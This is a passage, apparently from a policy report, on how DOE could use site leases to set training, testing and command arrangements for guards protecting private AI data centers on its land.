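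The third route is a site lease, which matters most on DOE land, where the department plans to let private companies build AI data centers. DOE's training rule, Part 1046, may not apply to a tenant's guards just because they work on DOE land, since it covers DOE's contractors and those guards would normally work for the tenant. If DOE's protective force guarded the building, Part 1046 would apply to those officers, but they would still need a new task list covering tampering, escorts and shutdowns.

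DOE could use the lease to name the training standard, reserve the right to test guards without notice, and state who commands if an attack crosses from the data center onto the rest of the site. The chain of command is important because the tenant's guards would not automatically have the federal arrest powers of DOE's officers. The two forces might also use different radios and have different rules on deadly force, so they should train together before the data center opens.
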